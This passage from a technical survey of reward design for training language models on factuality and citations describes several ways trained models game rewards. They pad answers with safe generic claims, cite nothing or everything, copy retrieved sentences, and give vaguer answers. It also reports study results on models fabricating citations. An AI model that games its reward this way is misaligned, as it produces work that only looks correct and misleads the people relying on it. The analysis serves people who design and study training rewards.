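| RL, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| RL, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |
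| Qwen3-4B | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7 | 58.7 |
| RL, VeriScore | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4 | 57.5 |
| RL, Binary RAR | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0 | 58.2 |

For the 8B model, Binary RAR led VeriScore by three points on long answers, but the two differed much more in reply quality, with VeriScore losing 12.5 points on AlpacaEval and Binary RAR losing 0.8. Rewarding overall quality increased hallucination in long answers but slightly reduced it in short ones. When Chen, Asai and colleagues corrected a factual error in one sample reply, the judge's rating rose by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

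After training with Binary RAR, the 8B model made 13.6 claims per biography instead of 30.0, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Unsupported claims fell from about 21 to 5. The typical biography therefore still contained several unsupported claims, even though the reward gives no credit for a nearly error-free answer.

Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training when the score on any capability test fell by more than 10%, which ended the VeriScore run early, at 1,000 steps. They reported final scores on the same tests, so the rule may have made those scores look somewhat better. The rule is unlikely to explain the AlpacaEval gap, because VeriScore reduced performance more in half the training time.

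### Why the coarser reward could win

An all-or-nothing reward can be very sparse when replies contain many doubtful claims, but the policy can leave those claims out and pass more often. A biography with 30 claims, most of them false, would almost never pass. Suppose instead that a reply contains eight claims that are each right 98% of the time and two that are each right half the time. If errors are independent, it passes 21% of the time. Without the two doubtful claims, it passes 85% of the time.

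At a pass rate of 21%, about 85% of groups of eight contain both passes and failures, so GRPO usually gets a training signal. Rollouts that happen to leave out a doubtful claim pass more often, and training reinforces the omission. The policy can learn this without knowing the missing fact. Omitting claims doesn't help when the reward requires a correct short answer, which is why that reward can stay at zero for thousands of rollouts.

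The all-or-nothing reward also gives no credit for adding trivial true claims. A reply with a false claim scores zero whatever else it says, so the policy has to remove or correct the error to earn the reward. If the reward is the share of correct claims, the policy can instead raise its score by adding safe, general statements. This is easier than fixing the error because the same kind of statement works for many questions.

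Measurement noise could be a third reason. The extractor might split the same sentence into two claims in one reply and three in another, which changes the share slightly even if accuracy is the same. GRPO's normalization can turn these small differences into large advantages. The all-or-nothing reward gives every reply that passes the same score, so these differences have no effect among passing replies.

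In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Chen, Asai and colleagues add a theoretical argument that the method makes replies with errors less likely while preserving the distribution of error-free ones. This follows from the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, in which all rewarded answers keep their relative proportions. But the plain share also gives every fully supported reply one point, so those replies would keep their relative proportions too. The two rewards differ more on true claims that the documents don't cover. The share penalizes such claims, which pushes the policy towards well-documented generalities.

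An all-or-nothing reward penalizes long replies, because each additional claim is another chance for the grader to make a mistake. If the grader wrongly marks 2% of true claims as contradicted, an error-free reply fails 18% of the time with ten claims and 45% of the time with 30. The policy can therefore learn to write less even when everything it would have added is correct.

### Full marks for "I don't know"

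Binary RAR rewards an abstention on a short question as much as a correct answer, so its confidence threshold for answering is 100%. Below that threshold, only the KL penalty favors continuing to answer.

In the exact solution, the penalty preserves the starting ratio of correct answers to abstentions. If the starting policy answers a question correctly 50% of the time and abstains 2% of the time, and training removes the wrong answers, it will be correct in 50 of every 52 responses, or 96%. If it starts at 1% correct and 5% abstentions, it will abstain 83% of the time. The policy would therefore usually answer questions it often got right before training and abstain on those it rarely got right, even though the reward scores correct answers and abstentions equally.

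This depends on a starting model that sometimes abstains. It also describes an ideal optimum, but in a real run abstention can spread to questions the policy could answer, as it did with R-Tuning.

The results are fairly close to the ideal. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. On the PopQA questions it attempted, it was right 40.2% of the time, up from 22.3% before training. On GPQA, the same measure reached 60.9%, up from 49.4%. These figures imply that it lost only about one correct PopQA answer for every 20 additional abstentions, if it otherwise answered as before. When Chen, Asai and colleagues told it to guess, its accuracy was slightly higher than before training on both sets, so it could still produce the answers.

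### Changing the penalty and the reward

In the KL ablation, setting β to 0.001 led to short, uninformative replies, yet the main Qwen3-8B run used the same value and its AlpacaEval score barely changed. Chen, Asai and colleagues don't say which model the ablation used. It was probably Qwen3-4B, whose main run used a β of 0.003, which would make the results consistent.

The all-or-nothing reward doesn't prevent reward hacking by itself. In the ablation, a model gave vaguer or shorter answers when the penalty was too weak, although the conference version's lay summary says that models can't cheat this way. A designer should try several values of β on the model being trained and track the number of correct claims as well as the hallucination rate.

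Chen, Asai and colleagues also tested three variants of the reward, all of which gave a worse trade-off between hallucination and reply quality:

- *Binary VeriScore* gives one point if the share of supported claims reaches 0.5. It remained sensitive to writing style.
- *Conflict-only VeriScore* uses the share of claims that no document contradicts. The policy responded with true but less relevant statements.
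- *A graded version of Binary RAR* asks the same verifier for a score from 0 to 10. The policy exploited the verifier's preference for certain styles.

The first variant shows that a binary reward does not by itself prevent hacking. A reply can pass with nearly half of its claims unsupported, and padding can make a weak reply pass. The second shows that testing for contradiction is also not enough. The graded version's scale measures the verifier's confidence that the reply contains an error, not the number of errors, so the comparison is less direct than it sounds. None of the variants required every extracted claim to have support, so it isn't clear whether checking the whole reply at once matters, or only requiring that it contain no errors.

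### Giving each claim its own credit

Both kinds of reward combine the verdicts on a reply's claims into one number. If a reply with nine true claims and one false one scores above its group's average, GRPO therefore makes the false claim more likely too. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by assigning each verdict to the words that state the claim.

Their method applies to facts in the model's reasoning. GPT-4o extracts each fact and marks its tokens, and a smaller verifier compares the fact with the evidence and gives a score r between −1 (contradicted) and 1 (supported). The verifier then scores the fact again without the most relevant evidence sentence. If the score barely changes, the first verdict probably didn't depend on the evidence, so the method gives it a low reliability weight w. For a rollout with advantage A, the fact's tokens get

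$$(1-w)\,A + w\,r\,|A|$$

With A = 1 and w = 0.7, a false statement that scores −0.8 gets −0.26, and a true one that scores 0.9 gets 0.93, so training discourages the first and reinforces the second within the same rollout. In a failed rollout with A = −1, the true statement would get +0.33, so training would still reinforce it despite mistakes elsewhere.

With this method, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct averaged 25.4 on four hallucination tests, compared with 23.2 for GRPO with format and answer rewards on the same data. Spreading the facts' credit over whole sentences lowered the average to 24.4, as did treating every verdict as equally reliable. Rounding each verdict to −1, 0 or 1 lowered it to 24.9. Coarse scores therefore didn't help when applied to single claims here, although they did help when applied to whole replies in the Binary RAR experiments. These findings are compatible because the policy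 can't dilute a verdict that applies only to one claim's tokens.

These differences are small. Accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 was ten points higher than with GRPO, which is puzzling because Xie and colleagues trained on mathematics with ordinary GRPO in both cases. Some other difference between the runs may have contributed to the gains. The hallucination tests used short questions, and the experiments didn't include Binary RAR, so it is still unclear whether this approach would improve long replies.

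### Retraining by other teams

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) retrained models with the three-term reward and with Binary RAR as baselines for their own method. That method labels each step of the model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, has GPT-5 rewrite the answer to keep only the reliable content, and fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. Their score combines the share of a reply's claims that are supported with a measure of whether it has enough supported claims, so a very short reply scores badly. The table gives averages over five long-form test sets.

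| Model | Before training | Three-term reward | Binary RAR | Rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

Both rewards raised Llama's score by more than six points but barely changed the scores of the two Qwen models on which Chen, Asai and colleagues reported large gains. The different metric doesn't seem to explain this. If a biography keeps its correct claims and loses most of its false ones, the combined score should rise sharply, but Qwen3-8B's score with Binary RAR rose only from 39.90 to 40.05. The retrained model apparently never learned to drop false claims. The cause could be the training prompts, run length or KL setting, and a team testing its own method has little reason to tune the baselines. Still, the results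 don't support the idea that Binary RAR is clearly better than the three-term reward.

A replication study, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), casts more doubt on claim-level scores. Amatya, Setty and colleagues rebuilt five methods, including the three-term reward but not Binary RAR, and could not fully reproduce any of them. When they trained all five on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them in the same way on four test sets, the only significant improvements over the untrained model were two results on long answers.

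They trained with the three-term reward for a tenth of the published number of steps and updated only a small set of added weights. Precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, while the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. They say the results show what a tenth of the training budget achieves, not how well the method itself works. This seems right, since the reward never rose during the run.

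Amatya and colleagues' findings about the metric are harder to dismiss. They found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies from the model trained with the three-term reward. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that wrote long answers. They also report that changing the evidence source, the expected number of claims or the judging model moved the scores more than any training method did. A three-point difference between two rewards, such as the one between Binary RAR and VeriScore on Qwen3-8B, could therefore disappear or reverse under another grader. The 11.7-point gap on AlpacaEval is the better reason to prefer Binary RAR to an unmodified share of supported claims, because it comes from a different kind of test.

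## Scoring citations: existence, support and coverage

A grader that only looks for contradictions can miss invented references. Citations therefore need separate checks for whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether every claim that needs a source has one.

### Rewarding references that exist

A 2026 course project at Stanford University trained a model to write references from memory and rewarded it for real ones. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a program that looks up each reference:

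1. The program extracts the references from the end of the answer.
2. If a reference includes a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication), the program looks it up in CrossRef, a registry of publications, and rejects the reference if the titles differ.
3. If there is no DOI, it searches CrossRef and OpenAlex, an index of academic work, by title and author.
4. It scores the candidates mostly on how closely the title matches, and accepts the reference if the best score is high enough.

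On 47 references that Goyal already knew to be real or fake, the program accepted no fake ones and rejected about 8% of the real ones. It accepted 35, all of them real, so at most 12 of the 47 were fake. Even with no mistakes on 12 fakes, the program's true rate of accepting fakes could be as high as 22%.

For an answer with N references, the reward is

$$R = \frac{N_{\text{valid}} - 2N_{\text{invalid}}}{N} - 0.1\,\frac{k}{|S|}$$

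where k is the number of sentences without a citation and |S| is the number of sentences. An answer with no references gets −1. An answer with one real and six invented references gets (1 − 12)/7, or −1.57, before the coverage term. If half its sentences have no citation, the coverage term subtracts another 0.05. Making one more of the seven references real would add 0.43, so coverage has little weight.

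Goyal trained the model with GRPO on 1,479 questions about COVID-19, with four rollouts per question, and tested it on 40 other medical questions with four answers each. The best checkpoint came at step 750.

| | Before training | Step 750 |
|---|---|---|
| References that failed the check | 85.5% | 76.7% |
| References per answer | 7.2 | 7.7 |
| Real references in all 160 answers | 168 | 287 |
| Answers with no real reference | 39% | 28% |
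| References that include a DOI | 54% | 14% |

Scores improved on 30 of the 40 questions, which would be unlikely by chance. But Goyal used only one test set and one random seed, and picking the best checkpoint on the same 40 questions probably inflated the result a little. Further training raised the failure rate again, to between 78% and 80%. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters and none of this training had a failure rate of 68.5%, so using a larger model helped more than the training did.

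Part of the gain may come from the model giving fewer DOIs. The program rejects a reference that has the right title and authors but the wrong DOI, and it can accept the same reference without the DOI. In a sample answer about irritable bowel syndrome, the untrained model gave eight references, and four failed because the DOI belonged to a different paper. Leaving out a wrong DOI helps the reader slightly, but it doesn't mean that the model can recall more papers.

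The trained model also cited famous papers more often. Mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 68 to 89 across the 160 answers. This helped on common topics, where landmark papers are often the right ones to cite. On a question about how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the untrained model cited a study on that effect. The trained model instead cited better-known cannabidiol research on anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia, which doesn't answer the question. The reward has no term for relevance, so it did not penalise the irrelevant citations.

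### What the penalty for fakes changes

Goyal counts an invented reference twice as heavily as a real one so that a few lucky hits can't earn a positive score. If a share q of the references is real, the main term of the reward is

$$q - 2(1-q) = 3q - 2$$

When every answer in a group has references and equal coverage, the double penalty has no effect, because GRPO's normalization gives 3q − 2 and plain q the same advantages.

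It does matter for answers without references. They get −1, and 3q − 2 is only above −1 when more than a third of the references are real. The untrained model was at 14.5% and the trained one at 23.3%, so both would have scored higher by citing nothing. Goyal set the −1 to prevent exactly this. The model kept citing anyway, probably because it almost never wrote an answer without references for GRPO to reinforce. If an invented reference counts w times as much as a real one, citing beats the −1 when

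$$q > \frac{w-1}{w+1}$$

With w = 1 the threshold is zero, so a lighter penalty would have closed the loophole, as would a lower score for citing nothing.

The model would have learned nothing from a binary reward for getting all seven references right. If 14.5% of references are real and they are independent, the probability that all seven are real is 0.145⁷, or about one in 740,000 answers. One pass through Goyal's training questions produces about 5,900 answers. The true probability is probably higher because errors cluster somewhat, but it is still far too low to train on. No reference was real in 39% of answers, compared with about 33% expected for seven independent references. With the proportional reward, only about 10% of groups had four identical scores early in training, and this fell to 2%.

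The easiest way to earn an all-or-nothing reward would be to cite less. An answer with a single reference would pass 14.5% of the time. Goyal's untrained model fits this pattern, since its few answers with a positive reward averaged 2.5 references. After training, the positive answers averaged 7.5, which Goyal treats as strong evidence that the model wasn't gaming the reward. However, these averages come from only three of 160 answers before training (1.9%) and four of 160 after it (2.5%).

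### Does post-training cause fabricated citations?

Goyal's reward checks whether references exist, but most rewards in ordinary training don't. A model trained to please graders who never look up sources might learn to invent them. Naboulsi (2026) tested this idea in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a pre-registered study that fixed its hypotheses and analyses before any model answered a question.

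The 900 questions cover US federal case law, medicine and other academic research. A third ask about well-known sources, a third about real but obscure ones, and a third about things that don't exist, so that any citation offered for them is false. Naboulsi put the questions to 12 checkpoints from three families of open models. Each family had a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, a version after preference tuning, and the final release. Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts:

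- The question alone.
- The question with a request for at least two academic citations.
- The question with a note that admitting uncertainty is better than a wrong citation.
- The question with a request for a long answer and no mention of sources.

An answer counted as fabricated if any of its citations was invented. These are the estimated rates for two of the prompts:

| Prompt | Base models | Models after any later stage |
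|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 9.0% | 34.2% |
| Request for citations | 0.8% | 73.7% |

Asking for citations more than doubled fabrication in the later models. Asking for a long answer raised their fabrication rate to only about 45%, so length explains little of the increase. The low rates for base models don't show that they were careful, because they may have cited less often. The base version of OLMo-2, for example, gave a citation in 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for the final version. When Naboulsi added three more checkpoints, the rate for later models still rose from about 35% to 75%. But one new base model, Qwen2.5-72B, went from 48% to 72%, much like the later models.

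Post-training increased fabrication about as much for well-known sources as for obscure ones, contrary to Naboulsi's main prediction. Naboulsi expected a larger increase for obscure sources, where a model is unlikely to know the reference but can still answer honestly. Fabrication on those questions rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final ones. The odds of fabrication grew 1.09 times as fast per stage for obscure sources as for well-known ones, with a 95% interval of 0.98 to 1.21. With 15 checkpoints, the ratio was 0.93, slightly in the opposite direction.

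The study can't show that a reward caused the fabrication, because it compares finished models and never changes a reward during training. Most of the increase had also happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward. The odds of fabrication were then ten times those of the base model, and they rose to 17 times after preference tuning. A simpler explanation is that later models follow instructions more reliably, so when asked for two citations they can't look up, they invent some. They also give more citations, and each one is another chance for a fabrication to be counted. In the larger set of models, adjusting for the number of citations reduced the odds ratio for the request from 6.75 to 2.28.

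Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features, such as the number of citations and how well formatted they were. It preferred OLMo-2's final version to its base version in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% of pairs where both answers had the same number of citations. Half of its training answers came from post-trained models, so it may have learned to recognize those models rather than to predict what human raters like. Even so, a reward for the number of citations would favor the models that fabricate more.

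The exact rates are less reliable than the differences between prompts. Database lookups matched a human check on only 46% of 50 citations, partly because databases can omit real works. Naboulsi therefore added a language model with web search. On a later sample chosen to include many fakes, the combined system caught 78% of the fakes, and 78% of the citations it flagged as fabricated were actually fake. One person supplied all the human labels.

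### Support from retrieved text

When the policy can cite only text that a search returned, as in *ATTRICITE*, the grader mainly has to decide whether that text supports what the policy wrote.

Early systems relied on people to score citations. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) collected passages from the web to support its answers, and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) supported its answers with verbatim quotes. Both learned from human judgments of the results. In *SelfCite*, Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) describe such labels as slow and expensive to collect, and more recent rewards mostly use a language model's judgments instead.

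The citation reward in *DR Tulu* is a detailed example. A program extracts the claims in an answer, along with the snippets that each one cites. A judge gives the claim 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no support, which the paper calls recall. It also gives 1 or 0 for whether the snippets are relevant, which the paper calls precision. If a claim cites nothing, its precision is 1, and its recall is 1 if the judge thinks it needs no citation and 0 if it does. The two scores are combined into F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. The reward is

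$$0.6 \times \text{average F1} + 0.4 \times \text{share of cited labels that match a real snippet}$$

A reply to the hip question might score as follows:

| Claim | Citation | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines recommend surgery within two days | Full support | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Waiting longer raises the risk of death | Partial support | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Spinal anaesthesia is safer | A label that matches no snippet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
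| Most patients walk again within three months | None, but needs one | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A broken hip is a serious injury | None needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average F1 is 0.53. Two of the three labels match real snippets, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.53 + 0.4 × 0.67, or 0.59. Deleting the third and fourth claims would raise the reward to 0.93.

The precision score should almost never affect F1, because it lowers F1 only when the judge rates the snippets as supporting a claim but irrelevant to it. In practice, a claim scores 1, 0.67 or 0 depending only on how well the snippets support it. The judge also evaluates all the snippets for a claim as one text, so a policy can add useless snippets to a good one with no obvious penalty.

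The evidence that this reward improves answers is weak. *DR Tulu* gets most of its training signal from rubrics, question-specific checklists that a language model applies to the answer. When the researchers continued one training run with and without the citation reward, the two versions performed about equally well. The policy had already learned to cite from thousands of example answers before reinforcement learning began, so the citation reward may have added little. It might help more in a policy that has not already learned to cite.

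### Removing the cited sentence

Chuang and colleagues test citations without a separate judge. Their model reads a long document with numbered sentences and writes the numbers of the supporting sentences after each statement. If a citation is good, the statement should become much less probable when those sentences are removed, and stay probable when only those sentences are left. For a statement r, cited sentences E and a full document C, the reward is

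$$\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

This score adds the drop in log-probability when the cited text is removed to the change in log-probability when only the cited text is kept. The log-probability given the full document cancels out.

Suppose the log-probability of "surgery within two days" is −10 with the full document, −25 without the cited sentence and −12 with only that sentence. The reward is −12 − (−25) = 13. If the model cites an unrelated sentence instead, the log-probability might stay at −10 without that sentence and fall to −29 with only that sentence, for a reward of −29 − (−10) = −19.

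A citation can be scored by how much less probable the model's statement becomes when the cited text is removed. This measures how much the model relied on that text, which is usually a good sign of support but not always. If the model misreads a sentence, the sentence still makes the false statement more probable, so the citation scores well. A citation to a good source can also score poorly if the model knows the fact from memory, or if the document gives the fact twice and the model cites only one of the places.

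Chuang and colleagues used the reward for selection and preference tuning rather than reinforcement learning. They started from LongCite-8B, a model already trained to cite sentences, and sampled ten candidate citations for each statement. They trained it on 2,000 document–question pairs, with the best-scoring candidates as the preferred version and the original citations as the rejected one. On five sets of long documents, with GPT-4o as the judge, the average citation F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.9 after training, and to 79.1 when the trained model also chose among ten candidates. Answer accuracy stayed about the same.

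The reward has no charge for citing too much. If the policy cites the whole document, the first term becomes −10 in the example, and removing everything might lower the log-probability to −30. The reward would then be 20, more than the 13 for citing the right sentence. Chuang and colleagues excluded most candidates longer than 384 tokens, but the winning citations were still slightly longer than the originals. A model trained on these pairs learned to cite more instead of better, as the results on HotpotQA show:

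| Training | Precision | F1 | Average citation length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9 | 64.1 | 84 tokens |
| Unequal lengths | 62.9 | 60.5 | 153 tokens |
| Balanced lengths | 82.3 | 71.5 | 106 tokens |

They added random nearby sentences to a rejected citation whenever it was shorter than the preferred one, so length no longer distinguished good citations from bad ones. But with 8,000 training pairs instead of 2,000, citations still grew to 195 tokens and F1 fell back to 64.4.

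### Answers, citations and refusals in stages

*DR Tulu* and *SelfCite* score citations regardless of whether the answer is correct. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) links citation scoring to answer correctness in a method called Ground-GRPO. The policy receives a question with retrieved documents and is trained in two stages.

In the first stage, every question has an answer in the documents. A statement that contains the reference answer earns 0.5 points. A correct citation on that statement adds 0.5, and an incorrect one subtracts 0.5. A correct answer with an incorrect citation therefore earns nothing, the same as a wrong answer. A separate model checks the citations by testing whether one text follows from another. The policy also earns up to two points for format, and a badly formatted output gets no credit for its answer.

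In the second stage, half the questions have no answer in the documents. The model earns up to 1 point for refusing one of these and nothing for trying to answer it. If the documents do contain the answer, the model earns 0.5 points for trying, on top of the rewards for answers and citations.

These numbers set a threshold for refusing. Suppose the documents contain the answer with probability a, and the policy's statements earn an average of m points when they do. Answering is better than refusing when a(0.5 + m) exceeds 1 − a. With one correct and well-cited statement, m is 1 and the threshold is 40%. With three such statements, it falls to 22% if their points are summed. The reward therefore encourages more guessing on questions with long lists of answers, although a designer may have no reason to want more risk there.

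The first stage used only 300 questions and the second 3,000, with eight rollouts per question. The main measure, Trust-Score, averages scores for correct answers, justified refusals and citations. Across three question sets, it rose by an average of 11.5 points in models that reason before answering and 7.0 points in ordinary instruction-tuned ones. For Qwen3-8B on the ASQA questions, the refusal score rose from 42 to 67 and the citation score from 75 to 88. Both stages together gave better refusal scores than either stage alone for every model and question set. The first stage was so short that the extra training probably doesn't explain this advantage.

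Some results were worse. Without reasoning, Qwen3-4B's answer score on ASQA fell from 62.5 to 51.3, and its Trust-Score also fell. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B answered only 1–4% of questions before training and all of them afterwards, with refusal and citation scores between 22 and 39. The first stage never rewards a refusal, so it may have removed refusals from this model altogether, leaving none for the second stage to reinforce. A designer who trains in stages should check that the model still refuses some questions before starting the stage that rewards refusals.

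### One bad reference

A reader of medical advice may consider one invented trial enough to reject a whole answer. A zero-tolerance reward follows this rule, giving a point only if every reference is good. With seven independent references, it has the following chance of providing a signal:

| Chance that each reference is good | Chance that all seven are | Mixed groups, G = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.008 | 6% |
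| 0.8 | 0.21 | 85% |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 99% |
| 0.98 | 0.87 | 68% |

Zero tolerance is therefore useless for a model like Goyal's, but workable for a policy with good search results. Once most references are good, a proportional reward gives little more signal than zero tolerance. When 98% of references are good, 32% of groups contain only perfect answers, and both rewards give every answer in those groups the same score.

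Like extra claims, extra references lower the expected reward under zero tolerance but can raise a proportional one. A third option is to add a point for each good reference and subtract w points for each bad one, without dividing by the total. An extra reference then raises the expected reward if its chance of being good is above w/(1 + w), the same threshold as for answering under a penalty for wrong answers. With w = 2, the policy should cite a source if it gives the source at least a 67% chance of being good, however many others it has cited. More good references always earn more, so the reward needs a cap or the policy will pad its list.

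Grader errors do much more harm under zero tolerance. If the grader wrongly rejects 7.7% of real references, as Goyal's program did, an answer with seven real ones fails 43% of the time. Under a proportional reward, the same answer loses 7.7% of its credit on average. None of these experiments compares the two rewards directly, but the arithmetic favors starting with a proportional reward and switching to a stricter one once a pilot shows that a reasonable share of answers have no bad references. Even then, the designer needs a separate rule about coverage, because otherwise a model could avoid bad references by citing nothing.

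### How policies can game citation rewards

The table applies three of these rewards to four-sentence replies. Zero tolerance here means that a reply gets one point unless a citation fails to support its claim.

| Reply | Existence (Goyal) | Support (*DR Tulu*) | Zero tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four cited claims, three of them supported | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0 |
| The same claims without citations | −1.00 | 0 | 1 |
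| The same claims, each citing every retrieved source | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Four claims, each citing a real but irrelevant source | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Three safe remarks and one supported claim, the only one cited | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1 |

*Citing nothing* earns full marks under zero tolerance. The support reward gives such a reply zero if its claims need sources, but 0.60 if it consists entirely of remarks that need none. The earlier reply about hip surgery, with two well-sourced claims and two bad ones, got slightly less, at 0.59. A fixed penalty for citing nothing works only if it leaves the reply with a lower score than a typical attempt, and Goyal's version did not meet this condition.

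Neither of the first two rewards penalises citing everything. The policy can also cite one famous paper after every sentence and get full marks for existence and coverage. The best defence is to judge each source separately and count the ones that add no support. Chuang and colleagues' test does this, so their results showed the drop in precision. Doing this during training requires many more judgments. A reply with five claims and ten sources for each would need 50 instead of five.

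*Citing only safe sentences* is harder to prevent, because every citation in such a reply can be correct. The last reply in the table gets the highest support score even though it may barely answer the question. Ground-GRPO avoids this by giving citation points only to statements that contain the reference answer, so a well-sourced statement about something else gets none. Long replies usually lack a reference answer. The alternative is to check separately that the reply answers the question, as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did by adding a relevance term to their factuality reward.

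A policy that copies a retrieved sentence word for word and cites it will also pass almost any test of support. *DR Tulu* gives this as an example of reward hacking and uses a language model to compare rollouts during training and write new checklist items that penalize such behavior. A rule written before training could penalize copying too, but only if the designer had thought of it.

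## Partial credit for failed or incomplete answers

On a hard question, every rollout in a group can fail while some come much closer than others. One rollout might find the right guideline on hip surgery but misread the time limit, while another searches only for knee surgery. A binary reward gives both zero. Partial credit would give the first rollout something for finding the guideline, but the policy could then learn to collect that credit instead of answering correctly.

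### Extra rewards that leave the goal unchanged

This problem is much older than language models. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) cites a 1998 experiment in which an agent was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. The researchers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles near the start.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid this. They assign a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything in the rollout so far. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

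$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Their theorem is that adding F to the original reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the potential. No other extra reward has this guarantee in every environment. With γ = 1, the bicycle loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out, so riding in a circle earns nothing extra.

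### Why these rewards cancel in GRPO

Rewards for whole answers usually involve no discounting, so γ = 1. Over a rollout of T steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For the theorem to hold, the potential at the end must not depend on what the policy did. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard choice, which is to set it to zero. The total is then −Φ(s₀).

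The starting state s₀ is the prompt, which is the same for every rollout in a group, so all the rewards shift by the same amount. The group mean shifts by that amount too and the standard deviation stays the same, so the extra reward doesn't change the advantages.

Suppose the potential is zero at the start and rises to 0.5 when the policy finds the hip guideline. The rollout that finds it and answers wrongly gains 0.5 during the search and loses 0.5 at the end. The rollout about knees gains and loses nothing, so both total zero. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) makes the same point about any task that gives a reward only for reaching a goal. It keeps a nonzero potential at the end, which gives up the guarantee but speeds up learning.

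Potential-based rewards can help an algorithm that learns from the reward at each step, because useful feedback arrives sooner. They don't help when every response in a group fails and the algorithm compares only total rewards. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes its GRPO bonus as potential-based, but the bonus sums to the potential of the final response. GRPO can learn from differences in this sum only because the end potential isn't zero, so the guarantee for undiscounted rewards doesn't apply.

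### The price of partial credit

Partial credit changes GRPO's advantages only if its total differs between rollouts for the same prompt. It then also changes the objective. If a strategy is right with probability p and a failure earns b on average, the strategy's expected reward is

$$p + (1-p)\,b$$

If a correct answer earns 1, a strategy that is right 30% of the time and earns nothing when it fails averages 0.30. A strategy that is right 20% of the time and earns 0.3 for each failure averages 0.44, so training favors it even though it gives fewer right answers. This problem disappears if the policy can learn to answer correctly every time, provided that a failure always earns less than a success. It therefore matters most on questions that the policy never fully masters.

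Rewarding each milestone only once doesn't remove the problem. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that such a bonus can still change which trajectory earns more, and that a bonus at every step can favor long trajectories. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), on training web agents, knowingly accepts this risk to get more frequent feedback. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how closely the partial credit tracks real progress.

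### Exact match and word overlap

A cheap form of partial credit for short answers is word overlap. If an answer has a words, the reference has b words, and they share c, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{a+b}$$

In their memory-agent experiments of May 2026, He and colleagues first scored answers by exact match. The answer reward stayed at zero for several hundred steps, and the model could earn only a small bonus for correct formatting. When they switched to word overlap, the average reward was already 0.23 at step 5, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

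They suggest that exact matching would work with groups of about 128 rollouts instead of four, but their own result makes this doubtful. If 300 steps of four rollouts each gave no match, the pass rate is probably below 0.25%, which means at most 27% of groups of 128 would contain a success.

The new reward provided a signal, but the model improved very little. With the best of three training sets, the overlap score rose from 0.119 to 0.131 on one benchmark and from 0.141 to 0.155 on the other. Average ratings from a language model, on a scale of 1 to 5, fell slightly, from 3.27 to 3.22 and from 3.39 to 3.36. The best run lasted only about 106 steps, so longer training might have achieved more.

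Two of their sample answers show that word overlap can score a wrong answer above a correct one. For a question about a music service, the reference was "Spotify", and a trained model named Spotify in a 14-word sentence. The formula gives this correct answer 0.13. For a question whose reference was "24 days", another model said that approximately 33 days had passed. This wrong answer scores about 0.2 because "days" matches.

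The same thing can happen within a group. If the reference for the hip question is "within two days", the scores are:

| Answer | Correct? | Exact match | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within two days | Yes | 1 | 1.00 |
| Not within two days | No | 0 | 0.86 |
| Within ten days | No | 0 | 0.67 |
| Surgery should take place within 48 hours | Yes | 0 | 0.20 |
| Next month | No | 0 | 0 |

If the last four answers form a group, the only correct one gets an advantage of −0.67, while the incorrect "Not within two days" gets +1.23. Exact matching would have done less harm, because it would have left the policy unchanged.

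Exact matching would have rejected a plainly correct answer in the Spotify example, which suggests that it failed partly because of wording. A binary reward from a grader that compares meanings might have worked too, though He and colleagues didn't try one. Yang, Zang and colleagues got much larger gains from such a grader than from exact matching in their recall experiments.

### Credit for finding the right entities

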